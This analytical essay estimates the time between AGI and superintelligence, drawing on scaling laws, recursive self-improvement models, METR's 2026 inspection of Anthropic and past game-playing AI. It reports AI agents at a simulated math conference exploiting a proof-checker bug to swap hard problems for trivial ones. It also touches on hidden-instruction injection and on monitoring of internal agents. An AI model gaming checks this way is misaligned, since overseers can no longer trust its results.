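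Ngo also describes how a skill could suddenly become useful even if nothing had been overlooked. If each learner copies a technique correctly 90 percent of the time, it is lost on the tenth attempt on average. At 95 percent, it lasts for twenty attempts. Slightly better memory or attention can therefore double how long a group's knowledge lasts, and at some point knowledge builds up faster than it disappears. Machines might have similar thresholds, however carefully people had looked for improvements.

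Culture also weakens the comparison between the two brains. People with brains much like ours lived as foragers for most of our species' history, so the difference between a chimpanzee and an aerospace engineer is partly due to thousands of years of accumulated learning. Culture may even explain part of the growth in brain size. DeLong's *Would You Have Bet on the East African Plains Ape* quotes a philosopher who attributes to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich the view that the explosive growth of culture drove the growth of the brain, though the philosopher would put more weight on language.

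Language models have already taken in much of what humans have written down, so they can't repeat the leap our ancestors made by acquiring culture, but they might make another by building up a culture of their own. Genewein and colleagues point out that any output that saves work later, such as a proof, a program or a set of notes, can help other copies of a model or help train its successor. People need about twenty years to absorb a fraction of what earlier generations learned, whereas a new model could start with nearly all of it. Models could therefore become much more capable with no change of design.

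Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, gives another reason to doubt that superintelligence would stand to us as we stand to chimpanzees. He argues that chimpanzees can hardly understand human science or politics, while humans have concepts that apply to any future intelligence. For example, we already know that a computer spread across several stars could not send messages between its parts faster than light. This difference is real but may be of little practical comfort, since knowing the rules of chess doesn't enable anyone to beat a grandmaster.

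### The village idiot and Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2008 that the village idiot and Einstein are almost the same point on a scale of intelligence that includes mice, chimpanzees and possible minds far beyond the human. Most people, he thought, imagine a scale with those two at opposite ends. A machine moving steadily along his longer scale would seem unimpressive for a long time, then pass the least able person and Einstein in quick succession, and carry on.

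Human biology gives the picture some support. Einstein's brain had the same parts as anyone else's, and all people share the same basic design. If a machine resembled a human brain, adjusting its existing design could probably take it from an ordinary person's level to Einstein's. But that is only part of the way to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues set their bar above the level of whole research fields, far beyond Einstein, and the similarity between human brains doesn't show how much the design would have to change to get there.

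The scale also has no unit. Einstein and the village idiot are very close in brain anatomy but would be very far apart in a count of physics discoveries. Byrnes, who largely shares Yudkowsky's expectations, writes that geniuses "tower over" less gifted people.

How long AI would take to get from the level of the median person to that of the best person depends on how much effort developers have to put in. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the step would take two years if it requires a hundred times as much compute, and four if it requires ten thousand times as much. Yudkowsky's drawing is compatible with either. Computers took decades to get from the level of a passable amateur at chess to that of the world champion, even though the amateur and the champion have nearly identical brains.

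So crossing the human range can take a lot of effort even if the design barely changes. Yudkowsky's scale gives good reason to think that no major invention separates ordinary ability from genius, but it is much less useful for estimating how soon one follows the other.

### More of the same

Machines may need no new design if an existing one keeps improving with size. Over the past decade developers have trained larger models on more data with more computing power, and the results have followed fairly regular curves. Researchers measure a language model's error by how little probability it gave to the word that actually came next. That error falls roughly as a power law, which in its simplest form is

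error = (C₀ / C)^α

Here C is the computing power used in training, and C₀ and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. A larger α means faster improvement. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found an α of about 0.05 for language models in 2020. At that value, ten times the computing power lowers the error by about 11 percent, and halving the error takes about a million times the computing power. If computing power grew tenfold a year, reaching that level would take six years.

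This return could be better than it looks, because the remaining error may matter most. A small model soon learns that "the" often follows "of", but predicting the last line of a proof requires something closer to understanding the proof. Reducing the error by a few percent could therefore mean a large gain in skill or almost none. Genewein and colleagues list how scale translates into capability as the main uncertainty of this route.

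They also offer a theoretical reason to think the route could lead all the way to superintelligence. AIXI, the ideal agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, combines prediction and planning. It predicts by considering every program that could be producing what it observes, giving shorter programs more weight and dropping those that get an observation wrong. After seeing 01010101, for example, it favours the program "keep alternating" over the longer "alternate eight times, then print only ones", so it expects a 0 next. It plans by working out what each course of action would lead to under each remaining program and picking the course with the highest average reward.

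Training a huge model to predict internet text crudely approximates the first ability, and the approximation improves with scale. Letting the model search through possible answers or plan its actions when somebody uses it could supply the second. Genewein and colleagues conclude that today's approach, including current work on continual learning, might reach superintelligence "without fundamental theoretical blockers", though they call the arguments for this "neither complete nor conclusive".

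The theory describes what happens with unlimited computing power, and real machines may never get close. In chess, for example, a typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so a program that tries everything needs 35 times the computing power to see one move further. A thousandfold increase lets it see about two moves further, one for each side. A standard shortcut skips lines of play that can't affect the choice, which reduces the factor to about six at best. With that shortcut, the same increase lets the program see nearly four moves further. Genewein and colleagues say that brute force fails in practically every serious domain, and that the breakthroughs came from searching more cleverly.

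The chess shortcut is a small design change, and Genewein and colleagues attribute the threefold yearly gain in methods largely to many such changes rather than to a few breakthroughs. A forecast that effective compute will grow tenfold a year therefore assumes that designs keep changing. Hardware alone grows by a factor of 3.75 a year (1.5 × 2.5). If superintelligence took a thousand times the effective compute of the first AGI, it would arrive after about three years with improvements in methods and after more than five without them.

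Data may run short as well. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust high-quality text later this decade, and models that learn from their own unfiltered output tend to stagnate or get worse. A possible way around this comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. It searched for better moves than its neural network first proposed, then trained the network on those moves so that the next search started from better proposals. Language models can do something similar by working on a problem for a long time and then training on the answers that turn out well. But this requires a way to identify the good answers, which is much harder for a business plan than for a game.

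Models may also be limited to recombining the concepts humans have given them, a limit that Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's co-authors, calls the abstraction barrier. Genewein and colleagues think that if a model learned from as much text as today's models do, but the text contained only the science known before Newton, it would be highly unlikely to work out general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. The mathematical results of 2026 show that models can produce proofs nobody had written, which counts against the strictest version of this idea. But a new proof can rely entirely on existing concepts, and humans needed centuries of observation and experiment to invent those.

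If the barrier is real, a larger version of the same model would be faster and have more knowledge but would be no more original. Superintelligence would then have to come from using a very large number of machines, or from a design that learns directly from the world.

### A design that starts from nothing

Byrnes expects the second of these. He works on the safety of brain-like AI, and he thinks large language models will never become superintelligent, whatever developers add to them. They cannot found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year by themselves, his example of what an AGI should be able to do. Humans can, so some learning method must make it possible. He looks for it in the cortex, which has about 100 million similar units and which he regards as more or less one general learning method. He reasons that the method must be fairly simple because the instructions for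 building a brain fit in the genome.

Nobody yet knows how the method works, but Byrnes expects events to move very quickly once somebody does. He estimates that getting from the point where the new design is clearly relevant to AGI to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research and at most two calendar years. The design may reach that first point before it reaches AGI, so the time between AGI and superintelligence could be even shorter. He doesn't rule out that a single training run could take the design past both the first point and superintelligence in the same week. A machine as good and as fast as a person might need only one gaming graphics card, and training it from scratch might take a couple of weeks.

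He bases this on a contrast between two ways of learning. Language models imitate human text, which makes them useful early but gives them no obvious way to get far beyond what humans know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as the deaf children who created Nicaraguan Sign Language did without a grammatical language to copy, and it would be useless for a long time. But if a method could reach human understanding unaided, there would be no reason to expect it to stop there. His model is AlphaZero, where it was hard to make a program that taught itself to play as well as a skilled human, but making it far better than any human then took little extra work.

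Byrnes thinks speed, size, curiosity and the ability to copy the machine would be enough for this to happen, even if AI systems didn't improve themselves. He describes the result as something like a million very fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. These machines wouldn't know everything from the start, but if somebody asked them about a subject new to them, such as cryptocurrency, they would become experts after a day of study.

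AlphaZero is a weaker precedent than it looks. It could play as many games as its hardware allowed, with perfect rules and an exact result for each game. A machine teaching itself to run a company would have neither perfect rules nor exact results. The evidence since Byrnes wrote is also mildly against him, because language models now complete much longer tasks, and METR's measurements show no ceiling yet. This evidence doesn't refute him, because his test concerns projects that last for years, and METR's tasks are far shorter.

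A more direct objection is that new inventions usually work badly at first. The first useful brain-like system might need a thousand times the computing power Byrnes gives for a finished one. If better methods cut this threefold a year, as they have with current AI, closing the gap would take about six years. Developers could also make up for the system's poor learning by running it faster or running more copies. These advantages might then already be in use when the system reached human level, which would leave less room for a sudden rise afterwards.

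Byrnes replies that he can't think of any obstacle that would allow impressive results yet prevent superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of further work. He expects researchers to make the method efficient while it still looks unimportant, and if they get stuck, they can consult some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain. This is a fair challenge, but not seeing an obstacle is weak evidence when nobody knows the method. He also says his estimate of the computing power relies on a lot of opinions about what the brain computes.

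### One thing missing

Others think today's models are nearly AGI and lack only continual learning. A current model stops learning when its training ends. It can still keep notes, look things up and work with a long document, but its weights don't change. It is like an employee who starts every morning with the skills of the first day and a growing pile of notes. Continuing the training doesn't solve the problem, because new lessons can overwrite old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

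If this is the only thing missing, adding it might take a model well past the human level at once. Patel's argument about pooling what the copies learn would then apply. The model could count as AGI as soon as it learned as well as an ordinary employee, then outperform employees in one occupation after another without a second change to its design.

How soon an AGI became superhuman at a job would depend on how quickly that job provides feedback. A software tester gets feedback within seconds, so a thousand copies of the AGI could collect years of experience in an afternoon. Someone who opens restaurants learns only after months whether a location was a good choice. Copies could open many restaurants at once, but none of them would find out any sooner.

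Continual learning might also work poorly at first. A model that remembered most of what it learned, forgot some old skills and needed ten times as many examples as a person would be commercially useful but still short of human level. Later releases would improve it step by step, so nobody could name the day the missing piece was added.

Many researchers, including Hassabis, think more than one piece is missing. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the standard recipe of training followed by fine-tuning won't reach AGI without further ingredients, including better memory, continual learning and sound decision-making in changing environments. They expect that many of these may add to current models rather than replace them. But some faults could require more drastic changes. For instance, models still state falsehoods confidently, and they can mistake instructions hidden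 in a document for their user's.

Needing more inventions delays AGI, but it doesn't necessarily lengthen the interval between AGI and superintelligence, which depends mainly on the last skill to reach the human level. If developers need three more inventions and make one every two years, the first will have had four years to improve, and the second two, by the time the third completes the AGI. Only the third will still have most of its improvement ahead, as it would if it had been the only invention missing from the start.

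### Small changes that take years, and large ones that don't

Yudkowsky's scale and the comparison with ape brains are arguments for a small gap in design, but we can infer almost nothing from them about how long it would take to close. The human brain took millions of years to triple in size, but that doesn't make the change in design any larger. Scaling implies an even smaller gap in design, or in the extreme case none, but the owner of an AGI may have to wait years for the power stations and chip factories that a much larger version needs.

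Small changes can also take a long time to find. Byrnes mentions wheeled suitcases, which combined two very old inventions but became common only in the late twentieth century. If superintelligence needed one simple idea that nobody had thought of, an AGI might exist for twenty years before anyone found it, even though the two designs would differ very little.

On both the continual-learning view and Byrnes's view that AGI will come from a brain-like method, the important invention comes before AGI. Reaching AGI could take a large change in design, or even a completely new design, but superintelligence could follow very soon after because the same invention would produce both. These views therefore support a short interval between AGI and superintelligence better than they support the claim that today's models are close to superintelligence. Byrnes guesses that AGI is probably five to 25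 years away.

A large redesign between AGI and superintelligence could still be quick if machines did the research. If it required 10,000 person-years of work, a team of 500 people would need twenty years. A hundred thousand AI systems, each as productive as a human researcher, would need just over a month if they could divide the work perfectly and never had to wait for an experiment.

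## AI that does AI research, and what would slow it down

AI systems that can do research can also do research on AI, and each improvement they find gives their owner better researchers. In 1965, I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

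Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to the word "unquestionably". A better machine also faces harder problems, because its predecessors have already made the easy improvements. If the problems get harder faster than the machines get better, progress slows down even when machines do all the research. Progress may also speed up while people still do much of the work.

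### Better software on the same chips

Better hardware needs new factories, which take years to build. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that the research feedback loop could continue without better hardware. Suppose a company's AI systems find a training method that reaches the same level of ability with half the computing power. The company can now train a better model on the chips it already has. If the method also halves the computing power needed to run a model, the company can instead run twice as many copies of the old one. Either way, it has more research capacity for finding the next improvement.

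Weak versions of this loop already exist. Genewein and colleagues mention programs that search for better network designs and training settings, and AI tools that help engineers lay out chips. In these cases, people still choose the problem and decide what to do with the answer.

Genewein and colleagues also describe a loop that works through specialisation. Even with a good library, Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food. A group of AI agents that divided its work well would free up computing power, which it could use to run more agents with narrower jobs. So far, though, groups of agents benefit mostly from working in parallel, and their specialisation is often superficial.

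### Whether each doubling takes longer than the last

Whether the software loop speeds up depends largely on a quantity called the returns to research, or r. It is the number of doublings in software efficiency that researchers get from each doubling of all the research effort so far. If S is the level of software and E the cumulative effort, then

S ∝ E^r

To double S, researchers have to multiply E by 2^(1/r), which is 2 when r = 1 and 4 when r = 0.5. Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.

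Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that research effort per month is proportional to S. After each doubling of the software, the workforce gets through twice as much work a month. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives

length of a doubling / length of the previous one = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes four months, which is an invented figure. That is somewhat faster than the recent pace, at which software efficiency triples every year and so doubles about every seven and a half months.

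| r | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Total for five (32 times) | Total for ten (about 1,000 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4, 3.2, 2.5, 2, 1.6 | 13 months | 17 months |
| 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20 months | 40 months |
| 0.7 | 4, 5.4, 7.2, 9.8, 13.1 | 40 months | 18 years |

Nobody knows how many doublings separate AGI from superintelligence. Depending on r, five doublings would take from about one year to a little over three, and ten would take from a year and a half to eighteen years.

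At r = 1.5 the formula even fits infinitely many doublings into less than 20 months, which is impossible. Software can't get more efficient forever, so r has to fall at some point. Davidson and Houlden's model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore includes the distance to the limits of software, along with r and the initial speed-up from automating research. If r is above 1, the loop would start by accelerating, but the size of the whole leap also depends on how far away those limits are.

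### Estimates of r

When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is simply the first growth rate divided by the second. Cunningham and colleagues take an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, so efficiency triples. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they assume that research effort has roughly tripled too. That gives

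r ≈ ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

which is exactly on the border between speeding up and slowing down.

The inputs are much less certain than the neat result makes them seem. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of yearly software progress: 1.5-fold for the initial training of small models, 2.5-fold for the initial training of the largest models, and tenfold for everything developers do to a model. If research effort tripled each year, r would be about 0.4, 0.8 and 2.1 respectively. That range covers every row of the table.

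Eth and Davidson are more confident, concluding from past progress in AI software that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden build on their work in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which acknowledges that both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. Their agreement is therefore not independent confirmation.

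All these numbers also come from years when computing power was growing fast. Some improvements in method help only larger models, so researchers with a fixed stock of chips might not have found them or had any use for them. If so, r for a pure software loop is lower than the historical figures.

### How strong the loop is now

The table assumes that AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, doubling the efficiency of software less than doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by multiplying r by two more quantities. The loop can keep accelerating without more people or chips if

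r × (response of ability to software) × (response of research effort to ability) > 1

Each response is the percentage change in one quantity when the other rises by 1 percent. The measure of ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. With r at 1, the condition is met if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15 percent.

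The best available figure for the actual return is about 9 percent per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had found no clear productivity gain from AI in software engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 put their productivity gain from a model called Claude Mythos Preview at about fourfold, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

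With these numbers, the product in the condition is about 0.6. If staff and chips were held constant, each doubling of software efficiency would take roughly a third longer than the last. Staff and chips are not constant, so progress can still speed up, but the loop alone couldn't keep it speeding up.

The 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the return has probably been rising. If the first eight of those points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the current return would be 19 percent, above the threshold. So Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

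### What the companies and their inspectors measured

Anthropic has published a measure of how much of its AI research its own model, Claude, does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means that the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, doing large pieces under close direction. None of the work reached the top of the scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes that level as a system spotting a problem, deciding what to do about it, and developing, testing and deploying the solution without human involvement.

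Anthropic derived these shares from internal documents such as messages on Slack, its workplace chat service, so outsiders can't easily check them. The shares also don't measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude did 26 percent of the research instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Any further gain would have to come from tasks that people and the model do together.

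The evidence on speed changed during the autumn. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined the company from the inside, with access to staff for interviews and to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. In findings published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

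METR thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. On the benchmark index that Anthropic uses, the speed-up was 1.9-fold, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is sure that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up. It attributes roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, but calls this share very uncertain.

These findings don't necessarily contradict what Anthropic wrote in August. METR compared the company's pace with its own past, whereas Anthropic compared it with what the pace would have been without AI. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a rise from 1 to 1.9, the company would have reached about 1.18 without it, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. (The earlier period already included some help from AI, which this sum ignores.)

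In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Taken literally, that might meet the condition set by Cunningham and colleagues. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. A programmer who finishes a day's work in an hour may still have to wait until the next day for an experiment to finish running.

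METR's estimate has weaknesses too. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real gain, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the removal in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and he accepted that leaving it out makes METR's work harder to check. His worry is reasonable, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's judgment for the best available measurement.

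OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows that OpenAI thinks the models are worth the expense. But computing power is an input to research, and using more of it means a lower r unless progress has sped up to match. Naam's reading of OpenAI's data on its own research tasks also suggests that benchmarks overstate how well the models do actual work.

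The evidence suggests that AI has sped up AI research considerably at one leading company, but that the feedback loop was still too weak in 2026 to sustain itself. The evidence for the speedup comes from a direct but heavily redacted inspection. The conclusion about the loop depends on a rough calculation that a few more good models could overturn.

### Too few chips for the experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to think of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Nearly all the rest went into experiments. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers, most of them might have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

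How much this matters depends on whether extra thought can replace experiments. They also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If companies spend sensibly, an input's share of the cost shows roughly how strongly output responds to it. A thousand times as many researchers on the same chips would then multiply research effort by only about ten, the cube root of 1,000. If experiments are harder to replace than this assumes, the gain would be smaller. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how replaceable experiments are from companies' past spending, but their results were inconclusive.

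On this assumption, if better software increases only the number of AI researchers, research effort grows with the cube root of S, and the loop accelerates only if r is above 3. But a method that halves the computing power needed to train a model also halves the computing power needed for every experiment that consists of training such a model. If the computing power needed for all experiments falls at the same rate, research effort grows in proportion to S, and the threshold returns to r = 1.

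The disagreement therefore depends on how large the experiments have to be. Developers want to know what will work in their next model, which is usually larger than the last. If they can find out only by testing at nearly full size, they will use each gain in efficiency to run bigger experiments rather than more of them. If small tests are a good guide, the shortage will ease as software improves. The estimates of 1.5-fold yearly progress in small models and 2.5-fold in the largest suggest that some improvements show their full value only in large models, which makes it more likely that developers will need tests at nearly full size.

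Some improvements need few large experiments. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* mentions techniques that developers apply after the main training, which mainly require clever people to think of ways to get more out of an existing system. Large numbers of AIs doing research could speed this work up a great deal. It is less clear how far these techniques could go on their own, since they depend on what the underlying model has already learned.

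Training a model from scratch also takes months, while at r = 1.5 the fifth doubling in the table would take less than seven weeks. Eth and Davidson discuss this problem, but think developers can get round it by using more efficient methods to shorten the training run and by improving a finished model without starting again.

### Harder ideas

Researchers in most fields get less done per person as the field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite Nicholas Bloom's estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They argue that if effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, the same money could buy 18 times as many AI researchers in little more than a year.

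The example of chips supports the loop more than it first appears to. An eighteenfold increase in researchers is just over four doublings. At 1.5-fold growth a year, computing power per dollar doubles more than 20 times in four decades. By the formula above, r for chips would be about 5, even though ideas kept getting harder to find. The real value is probably lower, because the count of researchers leaves out the growing cost of their equipment. Still, the example shows that ideas can get harder to find without r falling below 1. r already includes this growing difficulty, so a forecaster who has chosen a low r because of it shouldn't subtract for it again.

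Progress may also come in spurts. Suppose that two steps each use half the computing power in training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts the computing power for that step to a tenth, the total falls to 55 percent of what it was. Even if the step needed no computing power at all, the total could fall no lower than 50 percent, and the loop would stall until somebody improved the other step. Some gains are also limited by the hardware. A program that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most become twice as fast on that chip.

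AI probably helps most with the parts of AI development that are easy to test, such as making a finished model run faster. It may help least with new model designs, where a fair test is expensive. Early progress could therefore look like the start of an intelligence explosion and then slow down, so a year of rapid progress would be weak evidence that the next year would be as fast.

### Data, laboratories and the abstraction barrier

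Much of what looks like progress in methods may be progress in data, as the AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued. Developers can remove the bad text from their training data only once, but they can keep writing new exercises for reinforcement learning, and AI systems can help write them. Simulations can also supply experience in proportion to the computing power available. DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent, for example, on a huge set of automatically generated tasks. Simulation works best where people can build a good simulator, which is easier for a game than for a hospital.

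More computing power can't speed up some experiments. Chemical reactions take time, heavy objects move slowly, and nobody can precisely simulate a new organism or the weather over long periods. A loop that improves only software avoids most of these delays. But a superintelligence also has to excel at biology and engineering, so a machine that had spent a year improving its own software could still have to wait for cells to grow.

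Lerchner's abstraction barrier would bring these delays into AI research as well. In his view, computation alone cannot produce a truly new concept, because a being that experiences the world has to connect the symbols to it. If so, the loop could run no faster than empirical science once it needed new concepts. The barrier probably would not stop the loop from starting, though, since most past gains came from small changes in method that seem to need little conceptual originality.

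### Telling better from worse

A loop that improves AI needs a way to tell whether the latest version is better. If the test is poor, the system gets better at passing the test without necessarily getting better at the task. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference at which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others soon copied it. Some agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

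Developers could have AI write new tests, or set goals that are hard to fake, such as making scientific discoveries. But discoveries are rare, so a system working towards them would seldom learn whether it was on the right track. Developers could also give AI referees the power to intervene, as the researchers who ran the conference suggest, provided the referees don't collude with the players.

This problem affects the interval between AGI and superintelligence more directly than the others do. Developers can compare a model's answers with those of competent people until the model passes the human level. After that they often have nothing to compare them with, so the loop of AI improving AI could lose the feedback that guides it just as it passes AGI. Proofs and programs that a computer can check would be affected least, and tasks that require judgment would probably be affected most.

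### People, money and politics

Human review can also slow the loop. The Decoder reports that code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, because staff can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. The company could let more code through unread, and it already limits human review in its security monitoring. An automatic monitor checks the actions of the roughly 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any moment. A second system flags about 100,000 records each week, of which about 50 reach a person. Reducing human review would speed up the loop but make mistakes and sabotage harder to catch.

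Scaling also needs money, electricity and land. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to an Economist report cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Even when there are enough chips, large models can spend much of their time moving data between chips. On the other hand, better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips. This feedback loop is slower than the one in software because chips and data centres take time to build. If the software loop worked well, a shortage of new data centres would matter less.

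Governments or companies could also deliberately slow the work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down on 12 September, while METR was at Anthropic measuring the company's acceleration. Genewein and colleagues expect competition between firms and between countries to work against a slowdown, and one company's experience that autumn fits their view.

None of these frictions has visibly stopped progress so far. METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a major obstacle in methods, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. But it said that its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the inspection and that it has no confidence in this conclusion.

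### Passing AGI during the acceleration

The loop needs machines that are good at AI research, but they can lack many other human skills. A system might design excellent training methods but be unable to calm an angry customer or fit a pipe. It also doesn't have to do all of the research. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, and objected that the company's argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. By November, METR had measured something like this acceleration at Anthropic.

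If the loop starts before machines match people at everything else, it can shorten the interval between AGI and superintelligence. In the earlier toy model, where dexterity is the last skill to reach the human level, the machine becomes an AGI in year 4 and a superintelligence in year 8. If the loop instead starts at the end of year 1 and every skill then improves four times as fast, dexterity begins 1.5 points below the human level and gains two points a year. The machine becomes an AGI nine months later and a superintelligence, two points above the human level, a year after that. The interval shrinks from four years to one, and the machine becomes an AGI in the middle of an acceleration that began earlier.

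The calculation assumes that the loop improves every skill equally, which may well be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. Progress could accelerate in the narrow abilities alone, because programming and optimisation are easier to check than most other work. If the loop didn't help with dexterity, the dates would stay at years 4 and 8, and the machine would have been doing most AI research for three years by the time it counted as an AGI.

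The narrow loop might also spread to other skills. A system optimizing only for benchmark scores could discover a way to learn from very few examples, or to learn on the job, that would improve almost every skill. Which of the two cases is closer to the truth probably depends on whether this happens. We can't tell from the 2026 measurements, because they mostly cover tasks that are easy to check.

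In both cases automated research comes before AGI. In the first, it causes most of the later changes, so it matters little when the last skill reaches human level. In the second, there is still a distinct period between AGI and superintelligence, but the world has already had years of machine-made discoveries in mathematics and software. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect that the future may be better described as a series of large changes than as a single step at AGI. AGI would come first, and people would have a clear signal that larger changes lay ahead, only if the loop stayed weak or the frictions stopped it early.

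## How long the interval might be, from past cases and from forecasts

Nobody has yet seen a general machine go from the human level to superintelligence, so the evidence comes from machines that went from beginner to champion at particular tasks, and from several groups' forecasts of how long the general case will take. The past cases mostly took decades, while recent forecasts mostly range from months to a few years. Either the forecasters are neglecting the past cases, or AI now improves much faster than it did when computers were improving at chess.

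### From beginner to champion

Chess took longest, at 49 years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) counts from 1957, when a program played at about 800 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the gap between two players' ratings. A beginner has about 800 points, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200. The count ends in 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902 and passed the best human rating.

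Both dates are open to argument. The figure of 800 comes from a graph, and AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, could not find the graph's sources. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that the computer was the stronger player overall. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, counts about four decades from beginner level to passing Kasparov.

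The ratings also show whether machines sped up once they had passed the best humans. They gained about 2,100 points in the 49 years to 2006, or 43 a year. By July 2020 the best program had 3558 points, a further gain of 47 a year. So progress hardly changed pace at the human level. Against the 2020 program, Kasparov at his 2006 rating could expect fewer than two points from a hundred games. If superintelligence means beating the best human by that sort of margin, chess needed another 14 years after 2006. (People and programs mostly earn their ratings in separate competitions, so comparisons between them are rough.)

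AI Impacts researchers have timed other tasks in the same way.

| Task | Starting mark | Finishing mark | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A beginner's rating (1957) | Above the best human rating (2006) | 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner level (about 1956, or 1961 at the latest) | About level with the best player (1994) | 33 to 38 |
| Go | Better than beginners (by 1987) | Better than the top-ranked player (2017) | Over 30 |
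| StarCraft, a video game | Beats someone who has just learned it (1998) | Strong professional (2018) | About 20 |
| Recognising images | Median of five untrained people (2012) | One trained person (2015) | 3 |

Some of the starting marks are guesses. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relies partly on a story that IBM's share price rose by fifteen points after the company showed its program to shareholders, which suggests that the program played at least passably. The finishing mark for draughts is better documented but still imperfect. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with Marion Tinsley, the world champion, who then withdrew because he had cancer, so Chinook never beat him in a match.

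*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses a program that won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the top-ranked player a few months earlier. The StarCraft case ends below the best human, since the professional DeepMind's program beat seems to have ranked 13th that season. Korzekwa (2020) adds that the program compares less well with people if it may not give commands faster than a human hand can.

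Image recognition is the outlier, with machines crossing the human range in three years, and the choice of humans may explain part of that speed. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses a test that allows five guesses at what a picture shows. Five people tried it without training, and their median score was 81 percent. The best human result on record, an error rate of 5.1 percent, came from a researcher who had studied the categories and practised on a few hundred images. Chess has had professionals for generations, but hardly anyone has tried to become very good at classifying photographs. If the top of the range had been set by someone as expert as a chess champion, machines might have needed more than three years to cross it.

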